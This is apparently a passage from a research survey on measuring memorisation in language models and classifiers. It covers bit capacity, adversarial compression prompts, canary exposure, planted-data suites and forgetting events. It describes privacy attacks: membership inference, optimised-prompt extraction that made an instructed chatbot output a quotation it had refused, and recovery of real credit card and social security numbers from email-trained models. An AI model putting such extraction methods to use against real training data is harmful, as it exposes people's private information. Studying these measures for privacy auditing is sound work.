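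Tan and colleagues also found that a model's output layer can limit the measured capacity. They attached the same kind of adapter to a model with random parameters and measured 0.71 bits per parameter. The model's output layer was so weak that no token could reach a probability above about 2%. When they added a single trainable number that multiplied the outputs, the result rose to 3.23. A model with such a weak output layer could in principle give every correct token the highest probability, and so reproduce a string perfectly under greedy decoding, but its measured memorisation would be only about half of the string's bits.

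Basareh and colleagues dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, arguing that earlier experiments trained models too briefly and tuned the training settings too little. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, and looked for the smallest model that could learn every fact. The required width (the number of values representing each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which implies that a slightly wider model can hold many more facts.

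However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which stores a separate set of trained numbers for every token. Their vocabulary grew with the number of facts, and so did the table. If the vocabulary grows in proportion to the number of facts $N$, the table contains roughly $N\log N$ numbers. The facts also contain roughly $N\log N$ bits, since each one picks an object from a list that grows with $N$. Their result is therefore compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter if we count the table.

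None of these numbers measures how much a commercial language model has memorised. Multiplying its parameter count by 3.6 gives a rough estimate of how many bits it might store if it were trained only on random strings. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the space available for random facts in a real model is orders of magnitude smaller than its parameter count, partly because structured knowledge takes up most of the capacity. This argument is theoretical, but it is a good reason to treat capacity as an upper limit on memorisation.

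### Real text needs an estimated reference

For ordinary text, nobody knows the true process that produces the data, so the score depends on the model we choose to represent it. For example, the artificial language in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) has strings of six tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 60. A reference model based only on the vocabulary needs 35.44 bits to encode a string, while one that also includes the grammar needs 20.93. If a trained model needs 15 bits, it has memorised 20.44 bits relative to the first reference and 5.93 relative to the second. Using the first reference therefore counts 14.51 bits of grammar as memorisation.

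A reference model that is too weak makes ordinary learning look like memorisation. A reference model trained on the same passage can cause the opposite error, because it may have memorised the passage too, and the trained model then saves few bits by comparison. If the reference is a model of the same kind trained without the passage, the score is close to counterfactual memorisation with the loss expressed in bits, and has the same problem with near-duplicates.

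For web text, Morris and colleagues used a large model trained on the full data distribution as their reference. As with random strings, they trained smaller models on data sets of increasing size. Unintended memorisation again rose until it approached the capacity measured on random strings, but then it fell instead of levelling off. At about the same point, the models began to predict unseen text better. The researchers argue that a model can no longer store each example separately once the data exceed its capacity, so it has to rely on patterns that many examples share. They first called this change grokking, a term for generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses the word.

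The scores of individual texts varied widely. In a model with 20 million parameters, most of the twenty highest-scoring texts contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the collection was mainly English. The reference model needs many bits to encode such rare text, so there are more bits to save. A reference is also most likely to be poor on rare text, so some of the saved bits may reflect the little that the trained model had learned about Japanese in general, rather than memorisation.

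### What capacity predicts about membership inference

If a model can store only a fixed number of bits, a larger training set leaves fewer bits for each example, so it should become harder to tell whether the model trained on a particular example. Morris and colleagues tested this with membership inference, using the model's loss on an example to judge whether it was in the training set. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of examples identified as training data that really were with the share of training examples found. Random guessing scores about 0.5 in their set-up. For a model of a given size, the score fell from nearly 1 towards 0.5 as the training set grew.

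They fitted an S-shaped curve to these results and used it to predict the scores for two larger models, with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They report that the predictions were accurate to within 1.5 percentage points, but only two of the six were that close. The printed formula also inverts the ratio of capacity to data size, so taken literally it predicts that membership inference gets easier as the training set grows, the opposite of what they found.

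The general trend is still plausible. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold about 5.4 billion bits. If it trained on 100 billion tokens, that is an average of 0.054 bits per token, or about 3.5 bits for a 64-token passage. The loss on the same passage varies by much more than this for other reasons. Morris and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack cannot work on the average training example of a modern language model. But a model doesn't divide its capacity equally among passages, and one that appeared hundreds of times in the training data may take up far more than its share.

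### Equal totals, different contents

A total in bits does not specify what the model can recall. Tan and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on 3,200 random strings. The adapter stored 54% of the bits. This could mean that the model had stored 1,728 strings perfectly and nothing about the others, in which case the right prompts could extract more than half of the data. The total would be the same if the model had stored 54% of every string. Encoding each string with the model would then still take about 324 bits, and random sampling would practically never produce one.

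The total number of memorised bits in a passage does not show how they are distributed across its tokens. Suppose two 64-token passages each have 80 memorised bits. In one, the saving comes entirely from a phone number and an address, which the model now predicts with near certainty. In the other, the model saves 1.25 bits on every token. Only the first passage reveals private information. To distinguish them, we can calculate the saving for each token and read the tokens where it is large.

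Researchers who know in advance which content matters can count only the bits in that content. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers of some training records and compared two ways of training an adapter. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the correct answers, stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits in eight-digit ones. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, stored none. It rewards the model for answers it generates itself, and the model rarely or never generated the secrets.

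Adding up the scores of separate passages can also count the same information several times. If a training set contains ten near-identical copies of a press release and the model saves 80 bits on each, the sum is 800 bits, although the model may have stored the text only once. Random strings avoid this problem because they share no information.

### Compressing a passage into a prompt

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose a measure for individual passages that also relies on compression, but counts tokens instead of bits. They look for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce the passage exactly under greedy decoding. The prompt can be complete nonsense. The adversarial compression ratio is

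$$\mathrm{ACR}(y)=\frac{\text{number of tokens in the passage } y}{\text{number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces } y}$$

One measure divides the number of tokens in a training passage by the number in the shortest prompt found that makes the model output it. The passage counts as memorised if this ratio is greater than 1, on the reasoning that if the prompt is shorter than the output, the model must have supplied the rest. "To be or not to be, that is the question" has 12 tokens with its punctuation, and a prompt of 4 tokens was found for it, giving a ratio of 3. For a less well-known passage of 26 tokens, the shortest prompt found had 45 tokens, giving a ratio of 0.58.

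Nobody can try every possible prompt, so their algorithm, MiniPrompt, searches for a short one:

1. Start with five random tokens.
2. Adjust them step by step to make the passage more probable, using the model's gradients as a guide.
3. If the model produces the passage, start again with one token fewer.
4. If it still fails after a set number of steps, start again with five more tokens.

The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio can be lower than the true one.

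This measure is harder to evade than the prefix test and doesn't require a choice of prefix length. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a chatbot not to give famous quotations, it refused an ordinary request for one, but a few optimised tokens still made it produce the quotation. They also prefer counting tokens to counting bits, because rescaling a model's probabilities changes the number of bits but not the greedy output. Tan and colleagues' experiment with the output layer shows how much the number of bits can change.

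A prompt token can carry more information than a token in ordinary prose. The search for a prompt can choose any token in the vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in Llama 2, so each prompt token can carry up to 15 bits. Ordinary prose is much more predictable. If a model needs four bits per token to encode a passage, a 23-token passage contains only 92 bits, while a 22-token prompt can carry up to 330. The prompt may therefore be shorter than the passage and still contain all the information needed to specify it.

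This may be why the method worked for Cooper and colleagues on both Wayne Gretzky's famous saying and Jalen Brunson's 2026 remark, which the model had never seen. The ratio was 1.21 (17/14) for Gretzky and 1.05 (23/22) for Brunson, so both count as memorised under the rule.

The test did not follow the original rule exactly. The released code checks whether each correct token is the most probable one when the model receives the true text up to that point. In theory this is equivalent to greedy decoding, but small numerical errors can make the results differ. Cooper and colleagues found that in 11 of 16 runs, a prompt the code had marked as successful did not produce the target. They therefore accepted a prompt if the geometric mean probability of the target's tokens was at least 0.9. For a target of 23 tokens, this guarantees only about a 9% chance of producing it by random sampling. The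 Brunson result is thus evidence against a slightly easier version of the test, and by a narrow margin.

Brunson's result also depends on his prompt containing several words from his statement, including "allowed", "worst", "think" and "scenario". Gretzky's prompt contains none from his. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for every token it shares with the target. With a penalty of one token each, a single shared token would lower Brunson's ratio to 1, and his statement would no longer pass. They have not tested whether this penalty works in general.

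Another option is to raise the threshold. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest comparing the ratio with what an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* reports in an appendix that far fewer passages count as memorised when the threshold comes from SMAZ, a program designed for short texts. This partly accounts for how predictable a passage is, but SMAZ captures much less of the structure of English than a language model does, so a predictable sentence could still pass. A threshold based on comparable unseen passages would account for both predictability and leaked words, provided they are searched in the same way.

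## Testing the measures where the right answer is known

To check a measure of memorisation, researchers can plant text in the training data and see whether the measure responds to it. They then know how many times the model was trained on the text, and if they generated it at random, the model had no other way to learn it. Planting a text doesn't guarantee that the model stored it, but a measure that gives the same result for texts planted 256 times and texts left out of the training data is clearly not working.

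### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted artificial secrets that they called canaries, after the canary in a coal mine. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Fill the blanks at random. In one experiment this gave "The random number is 281265017".
3. Insert the sentence into the training data a chosen number of times and train the model as usual.
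4. Calculate how many bits it takes to encode the sentence with the trained model, and do the same for every other way of filling the blanks.
5. Rank all the candidates, starting with the one that takes the fewest bits.

If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible secrets, the exposure of the planted secret $r$ is

$$\mathrm{exposure}(r)=\log_2|\mathcal{R}|-\log_2\mathrm{rank}(r)$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and $\log_2 10^9\approx 29.9$, so a canary that ranks first has an exposure of 29.9 bits. One that ranks thousandth has an exposure of 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. Someone who tried the candidates in the order the model ranks them would find the thousandth-ranked canary on the thousandth guess, instead of needing 500 million random guesses on average.

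The canary 281265017 ranked first. It took 14.63 bits to encode, and the runner-up, which differed in one digit, took 18.56. The model assigned the canary about 15 times the probability of the runner-up.

Exposure is a kind of matched comparison in which the other candidates are the controls. They are a perfect match because the researchers were equally likely to plant any of them. The canary's rank divided by the number of candidates is a p-value, and exposure is its negative base-2 logarithm. A random secret that nobody planted has a 50% chance of an exposure of at least 1, and about a 0.1% chance of at least 10.

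However, exposure does not measure how likely the model is to output the secret. In *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* (Carlini, 2019), the model's most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed the canary although it ranked first. Given the first four digits, the model completed the other five correctly. The researchers also tested Smart Compose, Google's model for suggesting sentence completions in emails. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which is well above chance, but their search for secrets did not come close to recovering it.

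Exposures from different formats are not directly comparable. A four-digit code's exposure can't exceed 13.3 bits, even if the code ranks first and an attacker could extract it from the model. A nine-digit number with the same exposure ranks only 100,000th.

### Checking exposure itself

Scoring every nine-digit number takes a few hours on a graphics processor, but scoring every 16-digit credit card number would take thousands of years. Researchers can instead score a random sample of candidates. If the canary scores better than all of a million sampled candidates, its exposure is probably around 20 or higher, but the sample can't show how much higher. Carlini and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to the sampled scores to estimate how many unsampled candidates would score better than the canary. The curve matched the scores well overall, but that is weak evidence that it is accurate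 at the extreme end, where a memorised canary lies. The resulting exposure estimate can also exceed the true maximum.

To check the estimates, the researchers wrote a search algorithm that builds up a secret digit by digit, always extending the most probable partial secret. It can find the top-ranked candidate in about 100,000 steps instead of a billion. For canaries whose true exposure could be at most 30, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Because the search looks for the top-ranked candidate, this result mainly confirms that the estimates are accurate to within a few bits near the maximum, and is not independent evidence that exposure measures memorisation.

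A stronger check uses models that should not have memorised the canary. A differentially private training method limits how much any single example can affect the trained model, typically by adding noise. Without such a method, a canary reached an estimated exposure of 31.0. In seven models trained with one, the exposure was between 1.1 and 3.6, even when the noise was too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. All seven values are above 1, the median for a secret that nobody planted. The models may have memorised the canary slightly, or they may have assigned its digits a slightly higher probability for some other reason. Planting several different canaries would help to distinguish these explanations.

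Exposure also works on real secrets if their format is known. The researchers trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees and estimated exposures of 10 to 52 for ten social security and credit card numbers. Their search recovered three of these numbers.

### Planting passages in larger models

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted more natural text: passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats and questions from standard tests. The core of their suite is eight language models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that text (with or without the planted material).

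The researchers randomly chose how often each planted text would appear, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In ordinary training data, a much-repeated passage may also be unusually simple, so it is hard to know which property made the model memorise it. With random assignment, the groups are equally simple on average. To keep the counts accurate, they removed 7,540 other training documents that matched a planted text. The planted material made up 0.08% of the smaller collection and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

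This design gives a measure two baselines. Researchers can compare a planted passage with the passages they assigned zero copies, which are ideal controls for a matched comparison. They can also score the same passage with the model trained without any planted text. This is similar to a counterfactual comparison, but one extra training run covers all the passages.

The suite's main findings concern how often and when a model sees a text:

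- With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion.
- The larger models memorised texts with fewer copies.
- When the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memorisation of them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that saw them throughout.

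### What known copy counts reveal about the measures

Because the copy counts are known, researchers can also use the Hubble models to find faults in a measure. Wei and colleagues tested several membership inference methods on the largest model trained with planted text. The table gives the results for passages from little-known books. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. MinK%++ scores a text by its least expected tokens.

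| Copies in training | Loss | MinK%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Neither method did much better than guessing on passages that appeared once. This could mean that the model kept almost no trace of them or that the methods are too weak to find it. The last row shows a clearer problem, because MinK%++ did worse at 256 copies than at 64, and the model can hardly have memorised less of a passage that appeared four times as often. Without known copy counts, a researcher might have mistaken this decline for a real drop in memorisation.

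An extraction test missed some memorisation that the loss revealed. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies than on passages with no copies, but the extraction test found a difference only at 16 or more copies.

The results also depended on the prompt. When the researchers gave this model the whole biography up to a missing detail, it supplied the detail almost every time at 16 copies. It did much worse when they gave it only the person's name. For the chats, the models' accuracy was close to chance when they had to choose the right personality description for a username. When they were given a description and asked for the username, their best result was 34%, at 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. From the first test alone, the models would have appeared not to have connected the usernames with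 the descriptions.

In one case, the researchers planted some questions from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to. They planted the questions in multiple-choice form, then tested the model by having it fill in the blank. Its accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, so someone using that accuracy to measure memorisation would have concluded that the model had memorised the most-repeated questions least. Wei and colleagues say their tests give only lower bounds on what the models memorised.

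### What planted text cannot show about natural text

The number of copies a canary needs to become extractable depends on the canary, the text around it and the rest of the training data. Finding that one canary needs 16 copies therefore does not show that a customer's phone number with four copies is safe.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, demonstrated this by fine-tuning models to rewrite informal emails. Each canary was an email whose correct rewritten version ended in a four-digit code. If the original email also contained the code, the models learned to copy it, and even after many repetitions in training they could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the email. The models could learn to recall the code after only a few repetitions if the original email did not contain it. Presumably, copying the code already gives a low loss,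 so training does little to make the model store it.

A canary test can therefore be wrong in either direction. If the code is visible both in training and in the test, the model may answer correctly by copying it, and the researcher will report memorisation that isn't there. If the code is visible in the canaries but not in some real records, the test may underestimate the risk to those records. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the code visible, hidden and replaced by a different one. If the model gives the replacement, it is copying from the prompt.

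They also found that a canary's exposure depends on the other canaries in the training run. Canaries with two copies had an exposure well above chance when they were planted alongside others with up to 64 copies, but their exposure fell to chance when every canary had two copies. The second run contained fewer planted emails in total, so the model may have had less opportunity to learn the format of the codes.

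Wei and colleagues had checked for such effects in Hubble by training three further models, each with only one category of planted text (copyright, privacy or test questions). The results matched those of the model with all three. But each of these models still had a mixture of copy counts, which is what Schwarzschild and colleagues varied. The check therefore does not rule out that passages with 256 copies affected the results for similar passages with one. Wei and colleagues also planted their texts during initial training, while Schwarzschild and colleagues planted theirs during fine-tuning.

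Canaries are usually less natural than the data they represent. Carlini and colleagues recommend very unusual canaries for estimating the worst case and more typical ones for estimating the average. But *The Canary's Echo* (2025) points out that a model is unlikely to produce a very unusual canary in ordinary use, even if it has memorised it, so such a canary can miss leaks through text the model generates. The paper proposes canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) adds that canaries similar to the private data may better reassure users that data like theirs is safe.

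Finally, planted text usually appears in exact copies, while natural information often appears in many wordings. In another Hubble experiment, the researchers planted paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recalled details from a name alone better than the model trained on exact copies. A test with identical copies may therefore underestimate how well a model recalls a fact that many web pages state in different words.

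### Three measures in an artificial language

Ghosh and colleagues controlled the entire training set rather than a few planted texts. They generated strings of digits or letters from grammars whose rules expand symbols into smaller parts with known probabilities. For example, a symbol might become 312 with 95% probability and 123 with 5% probability. None of these strings could have entered the training data from another source, and the researchers knew exactly which patterns a model could learn. They didn't know which strings the model had stored, so their experiments compare the measures but don't show which one is right.

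Let $M_e(D)$ be a model after $e$ epochs of training on data $D$, and let $D'$ be the same data without any copies of the string $s$. The first measure uses a fixed loss threshold $\tau$, and counts the string as memorised when

$$\mathrm{loss}(M_e(D),s)<\tau$$

The second is counterfactual memorisation, here calculated at each epoch as a share of the loss of the model trained without the string:

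$$\mathrm{mem}^{\mathrm{cf}}(s,e)=\frac{\mathrm{loss}(M_e(D'),s)-\mathrm{loss}(M_e(D),s)}{\mathrm{loss}(M_e(D'),s)}$$

The third, which Ghosh and colleagues introduced, is contextual memorisation. It replaces the other model's loss at the same epoch with the lowest loss that model reaches at any epoch:

$$\mathrm{mem}^{\mathrm{ctx}}(s,e)=\frac{\min_{e^*}\mathrm{loss}(M_{e^*}(D'),s)-\mathrm{loss}(M_e(D),s)}{\min_{e^*}\mathrm{loss}(M_{e^*}(D'),s)}$$

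Both scores are zero until the loss falls below the relevant baseline. Suppose we train one model with a string and one without it, and record their losses on that string:

| Epoch | Loss with the string | Loss without the string | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 10% | 0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.6 (lowest) | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 90% | 83% |

At epoch 4, the model trained with the string has a lower loss on it than the model trained without it, so the counterfactual score is positive. The contextual score is zero because the second model later reaches a loss of 0.6 just by learning the language, and the first model is not yet below that. By epoch 12, the second model has begun to memorise its own training strings and predicts this one less well. That raises the counterfactual score but leaves the contextual baseline at 0.6, the second model's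 lowest loss.

Contextual memorisation is always at least as strict as counterfactual memorisation, because if a model's loss is below the lowest comparison loss over all epochs, it is also below the comparison loss at the current epoch. Contextual memorisation therefore never begins earlier, and its score is never higher.

The contextual baseline depends on how well the other model learned. If that model trained on too little data or for too few epochs, its lowest loss will be too high, and ordinary learning will look like memorisation. The baseline also has the same difficulty with near-duplicates as the counterfactual score.

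Retraining a model for every string takes a lot of compute, so Ghosh and colleagues mostly took a test string about as frequent in the language as the training string and used the lowest loss on it as the baseline. This shortcut introduced little error in their artificial languages. But in natural text, two equally frequent sentences can differ greatly in difficulty, so the shortcut needs checking against a few retrained models.

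### Where the three measures disagree

In the experiment with Mistral-7B, the most frequent of the three strings was memorised first according to the fixed threshold, a loss of 0.2, but last according to both retraining measures. Rare strings are not always memorised first, as Ghosh and colleagues found an exception in another language. The measures also gave different starting points for memorisation in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text.

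The measures disagreed even more when comparing languages. The researchers compared a high-entropy language, whose strings are hard to predict, with a low-entropy one at the epoch when the model predicted unseen strings best. The fixed threshold indicated no memorisation in the high-entropy language and near-total memorisation in the low-entropy one. The retraining measures indicated that the model had memorised nearly all the training strings in the high-entropy language but only some in the low-entropy one.

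One pair of their grammars helps to explain this. Every string in both languages has 72 digits and results from 36 choices between two rules. In the first language, the rules are equally likely, so each choice contains one bit and even a perfect model of the language has an average loss of about 0.35 per digit (in natural logarithms). In the second, one rule has a probability of 95%, so each choice contains only about 0.29 bits and the perfect model's average loss is about 0.10. To get below a threshold of 0.2, a model has to memorise a typical string from the first language, but it only has to learn the grammar of the second.

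More training data also moved the measures in opposite directions. As the researchers increased the training set from 16 to 1,024 strings, more training strings fell below the fixed threshold, so memorisation seemed to rise by that measure. Counterfactual and contextual memorisation fell, because the additional data also helped a model to predict strings it had not trained on.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn a language optimally without memorising some training strings. Their evidence comes mainly from fine-tuning on small data sets for 50 epochs. They counted a string as memorised if its score was above zero, so a tiny difference in loss counts as much as a perfect recitation. The size of the scores therefore shows how much a model stored better than the share of memorised strings does.

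### Choosing a measure

Ghosh and colleagues do not rank contextual and counterfactual memorisation, because the two have different purposes. A counterfactual difference at any epoch could help an attacker work out that a string was in the training data, so it matters for privacy even if the model would soon have predicted the string without training on it. Someone studying the balance between rote storage and learning would want the contextual baseline. A fixed threshold is enough for someone who only cares how well the model predicts a text, whatever the reason.

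The computation required often limits which measure researchers can use. To check their ratio against counterfactual memorisation, Tiwari and colleagues had to train a separate small model for each of 50 passages, and repeat this for every random seed. The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Question | Access and cost | Baseline | Typical false positive | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
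| Fixed loss threshold | Does the model predict this text well? | Model probabilities; one pass per text | None | Common or simple text | Rare text that the model has partly stored |
| Discoverable extraction | Can the model complete this text from its true beginning? | Model and training text; one pass or a few outputs per text | None | Text the model could have predicted | Text that needs another prompt or more attempts |
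| Matched comparison | Does the model do better on this text than on similar unseen text? | As for extraction, plus unseen text; one test per control | Scores on unseen text | Any text, if the controls are harder to predict | Any text, if the controls include training data |
| Membership inference | Was this text in the training data? | Model probabilities, and often extra models; cheap to very expensive | Unseen text or models trained without the text | Unseen text that is easy to predict | Text that appeared once |
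| Tiwari and colleagues' ratio | Does this ending depend on its own beginning? | Model probabilities and random training prefixes; thousands of passes per text | The ending's probability after random prefixes | Answers the model can calculate | Slogans and licences that follow many prefixes |
| Counterfactual memorisation | How much does training on this example help, on average? | Training data and method; up to thousands of training runs | Models trained without the example | Chance differences, if there are few models | Text with near-duplicates |
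| Contextual memorisation | Has the model gone beyond what it could learn from the other data? | As above, plus the loss at every epoch | Lowest loss without the example | Ordinary learning, if the other model trained too little | Text with near-duplicates |
| Difference-in-differences | How much did training on this batch help? | Checkpoints and data order; one pass per text and checkpoint | Change in loss on held-out text | Batches that would have improved faster anyway | One memorised document in an ordinary batch |
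| Unintended memorisation | How many bits does the model hold about this text beyond general knowledge? | Probabilities from two models; one pass each | Reference model | Rare text that the reference predicts badly | Text that the reference has also memorised |
| Adversarial compression ratio | Can a prompt shorter than the text produce it? | Model gradients; a long search per text | Length of the text | Predictable text, or prompts that contain its words | Text whose shortest prompt the search did not find |
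| Exposure | Does a planted secret stand out from the alternatives? | Control of the training data; one training run | Secrets that nobody planted | Secrets that the prompt gives away | Real records that the model learns more easily than the canaries |

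## Tracking when a model forgets individual training examples

A network can forget a memorised example as training continues. To track this, researchers test the network on the same example many times during training and must decide what counts as forgetting. The simplest criterion is a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Forgetting events

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni et al., 2018) introduced the usual definitions for classifiers. A learning event occurs when the network gets a training example wrong at one check and right at the next. A forgetting event is the reverse. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards. Examples that the network never learns also have no forgetting events, but they do not count as unforgettable.

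Suppose a network is tested on the same photograph at five checks, and its answers are wrong, right, right, wrong, right. This sequence contains two learning events (at checks 2 and 5) and one forgetting event (at check 4).

Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so Toneva and colleagues checked an example only when it came up in a training batch, about once per epoch. Their count is a lower limit on the number of forgetting events, because a network can forget an example and relearn it between two checks. If we had only checks 1, 3 and 5 of the photograph, the results would be wrong, right, right, and we would count no forgetting events.

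The researchers trained networks five times on each of three image datasets. One dataset was permuted MNIST, which applies the same random shuffle of pixels to every handwritten digit. They then removed examples, starting with those the networks had forgotten least often, and trained again from scratch.

| Data set | Examples never forgotten in any of the five runs | Share they could remove without lowering test accuracy much |
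|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55,012 (91.7%) | 80% |
| Permuted MNIST | 45,181 (75.3%) | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,628 (31.3%) | 30% |

On CIFAR-10, removing examples at random lowered accuracy quickly. Removing a block of 5,000 examples generally lowered accuracy more if the network had forgotten those examples more often. The exception was the block of most often forgotten examples, because training on some of them seemed to make the network worse.

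The removal experiment suggests that removing unforgettable examples matters little because the network can learn the same patterns from other examples. Unforgettable examples therefore probably have low counterfactual memorisation scores and are probably not the ones the network has memorised most firmly.

The counts were quite reliable, with a correlation of 0.89 between runs with different random seeds. When Toneva and colleagues replaced the real updates with shuffled ones, they saw at most two forgetting events per example, so chance alone cannot explain the high counts. The model also tended to misclassify often-forgotten examples by a larger margin, which suggests that it was not just switching between two nearly equal answers.

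In another test, 20% of the CIFAR-10 images were given random labels. The examples forgotten most often were mislabelled, and none of the mislabelled examples were unforgettable. Counting forgetting events might therefore be a way to find labelling errors.

### Second-split forgetting time

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found that counts of forgetting events are unreliable for finding mislabelled examples. They suspect this is because networks often learn mislabelled examples late, which leaves little time to forget them. A high count is also ambiguous, because both mislabelled and rare examples can be hard to learn. According to Feldman's long-tail argument, rare examples may be worth memorising, but wrong labels usually are not.

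Their alternative has five steps:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it gets every example right.
3. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
4. After each epoch, test it on the first half again.
5. For each example in the first half, record the epoch from which the network never gets it right again.

This epoch is the second-split forgetting time. If the network's answers on an example over six epochs are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, the forgetting time is epoch 5. An example that the network still gets right at the end has no forgetting time.

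Suppose the first half contains a photograph of a horse labelled "ship". The second half contains many similar horses with the correct label, and training on them pushes the network's answer for this photograph towards "horse". Within a few epochs, the network stops predicting "ship" for it. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare kind has few similar images in the second half, so training on that half doesn't push the network's answer for it in a particular direction.

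Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with far more parameters than examples. The model forgets the mislabelled example first, and forgets the rare one only after much longer training. It remembers complex but common examples because the second half of the data contains more of them. The proof assumes that different kinds of example have unrelated features, and that the second half contains no rare or mislabelled examples.

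To test the measure, 10% of the examples were deliberately given wrong labels. The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a mislabelled example as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.997 |
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.377 |
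| Number of epochs correct during the first training | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.998 |

The values below 0.5 mean that mislabelled examples had fewer forgetting events than the others, the opposite of what Toneva and colleagues found. Training length may explain part of this difference. Toneva and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, while Maini and colleagues trained for at most 100 and stopped earlier if the network had been perfect for five epochs.

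The paper claims that forgetting time beats the other measures on every data set, but the simple tally in the last row did slightly better on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The advantage of forgetting time is clearer for cleaning a data set. Removing the examples that a network learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing examples at random, presumably because many of them were rare and useful. Removing the examples that the network forgot quickly improved accuracy when the data contained wrong labels.

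Forgetting time is a poor way to find rare examples. In an experiment with subgroups of different sizes, forgetting time was almost unrelated to subgroup size, whereas learning time was strongly related to it. Researchers therefore need both times to interpret an example that a network learns late. If the network forgets the example quickly, the label is probably wrong, but if the network retains it, the example is more likely to be rare or complex.

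The result also depends on the learning rate in the second stage. The network can learn the second half without forgetting anything if the rate is very low, and may forget nearly everything if it is very high. If almost all the examples are forgotten at the same time, or are never forgotten, the learning rate is the first thing to check.

### When a privacy attack stops working

A network may still label a photograph of a horse correctly after training on the second half of the data, even if it has kept nothing specific to that photograph. Jagielski and colleagues therefore use a privacy attack to test whether a network retains information about a particular example. They count an example as forgotten if, $k$ steps after the training algorithm last used it, the attack's success rate is no higher than a set level, $\alpha$.

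Suppose a membership inference attack with a chance accuracy of 50% is right 95% of the time just after the model trains on an example, 70% of the time after 5,000 further steps, and 52% after 20,000. If we set $\alpha$ at 55%, the algorithm has forgotten the example after 20,000 steps but not after 5,000.

To measure forgetting in difficult cases, the researchers choose examples that a model can get right only by memorising them. They train one model with these examples and one without, then continue training both on ordinary data. At intervals, they test whether the attack can distinguish the two models.

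They found forgetting in all three kinds of model they tested:

- **Images.** An ImageNet classifier trained on the chosen examples ten times in a single batch. The attack's precision, the share of its positive guesses that were right, took ten epochs to fall to about 65%.
- **Speech.** A speech recognition model trained on canaries with 20 copies each. Their exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after the researchers removed them, and to about 2 after another 40,000.
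- **Text.** In a language model with 110 million parameters, canaries reached an exposure of only 2, then fell to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps. The model had so little to forget that this result is weak evidence about forgetting in language models.

Repetition slowed forgetting. On ImageNet, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for examples repeated ten times, but was already below 70% after 200 steps for examples shown once. Models also forgot unusual examples more slowly. Examples that appeared just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate were forgotten more slowly too, because the later updates were smaller.

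Jagielski and colleagues argue that forgetting in this sense depends on randomness in training. An attacker who knew all the training data and their exact order could repeat the training run with and without the example, and see which result matches the real model. If training is deterministic, this attack works however long ago the model saw the example. The researchers tested the attack on a small set of clothing images, and it was still at least 97% accurate dozens of epochs later. (The paper's text and figure caption disagree about the type of model and the number of epochs.) When the attacker didn't know the exact order, the attack became steadily less accurate.

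They also prove that random sampling causes forgetting in a simple case, where a model estimates the average of normally distributed data. Two runs start with opposite examples, $v$ and $-v$, and then continue on random samples. After $k$ steps, the Rényi divergence between the two runs, a measure of how easy they are to tell apart, is at most

$$\frac{2a}{k}\,v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$$

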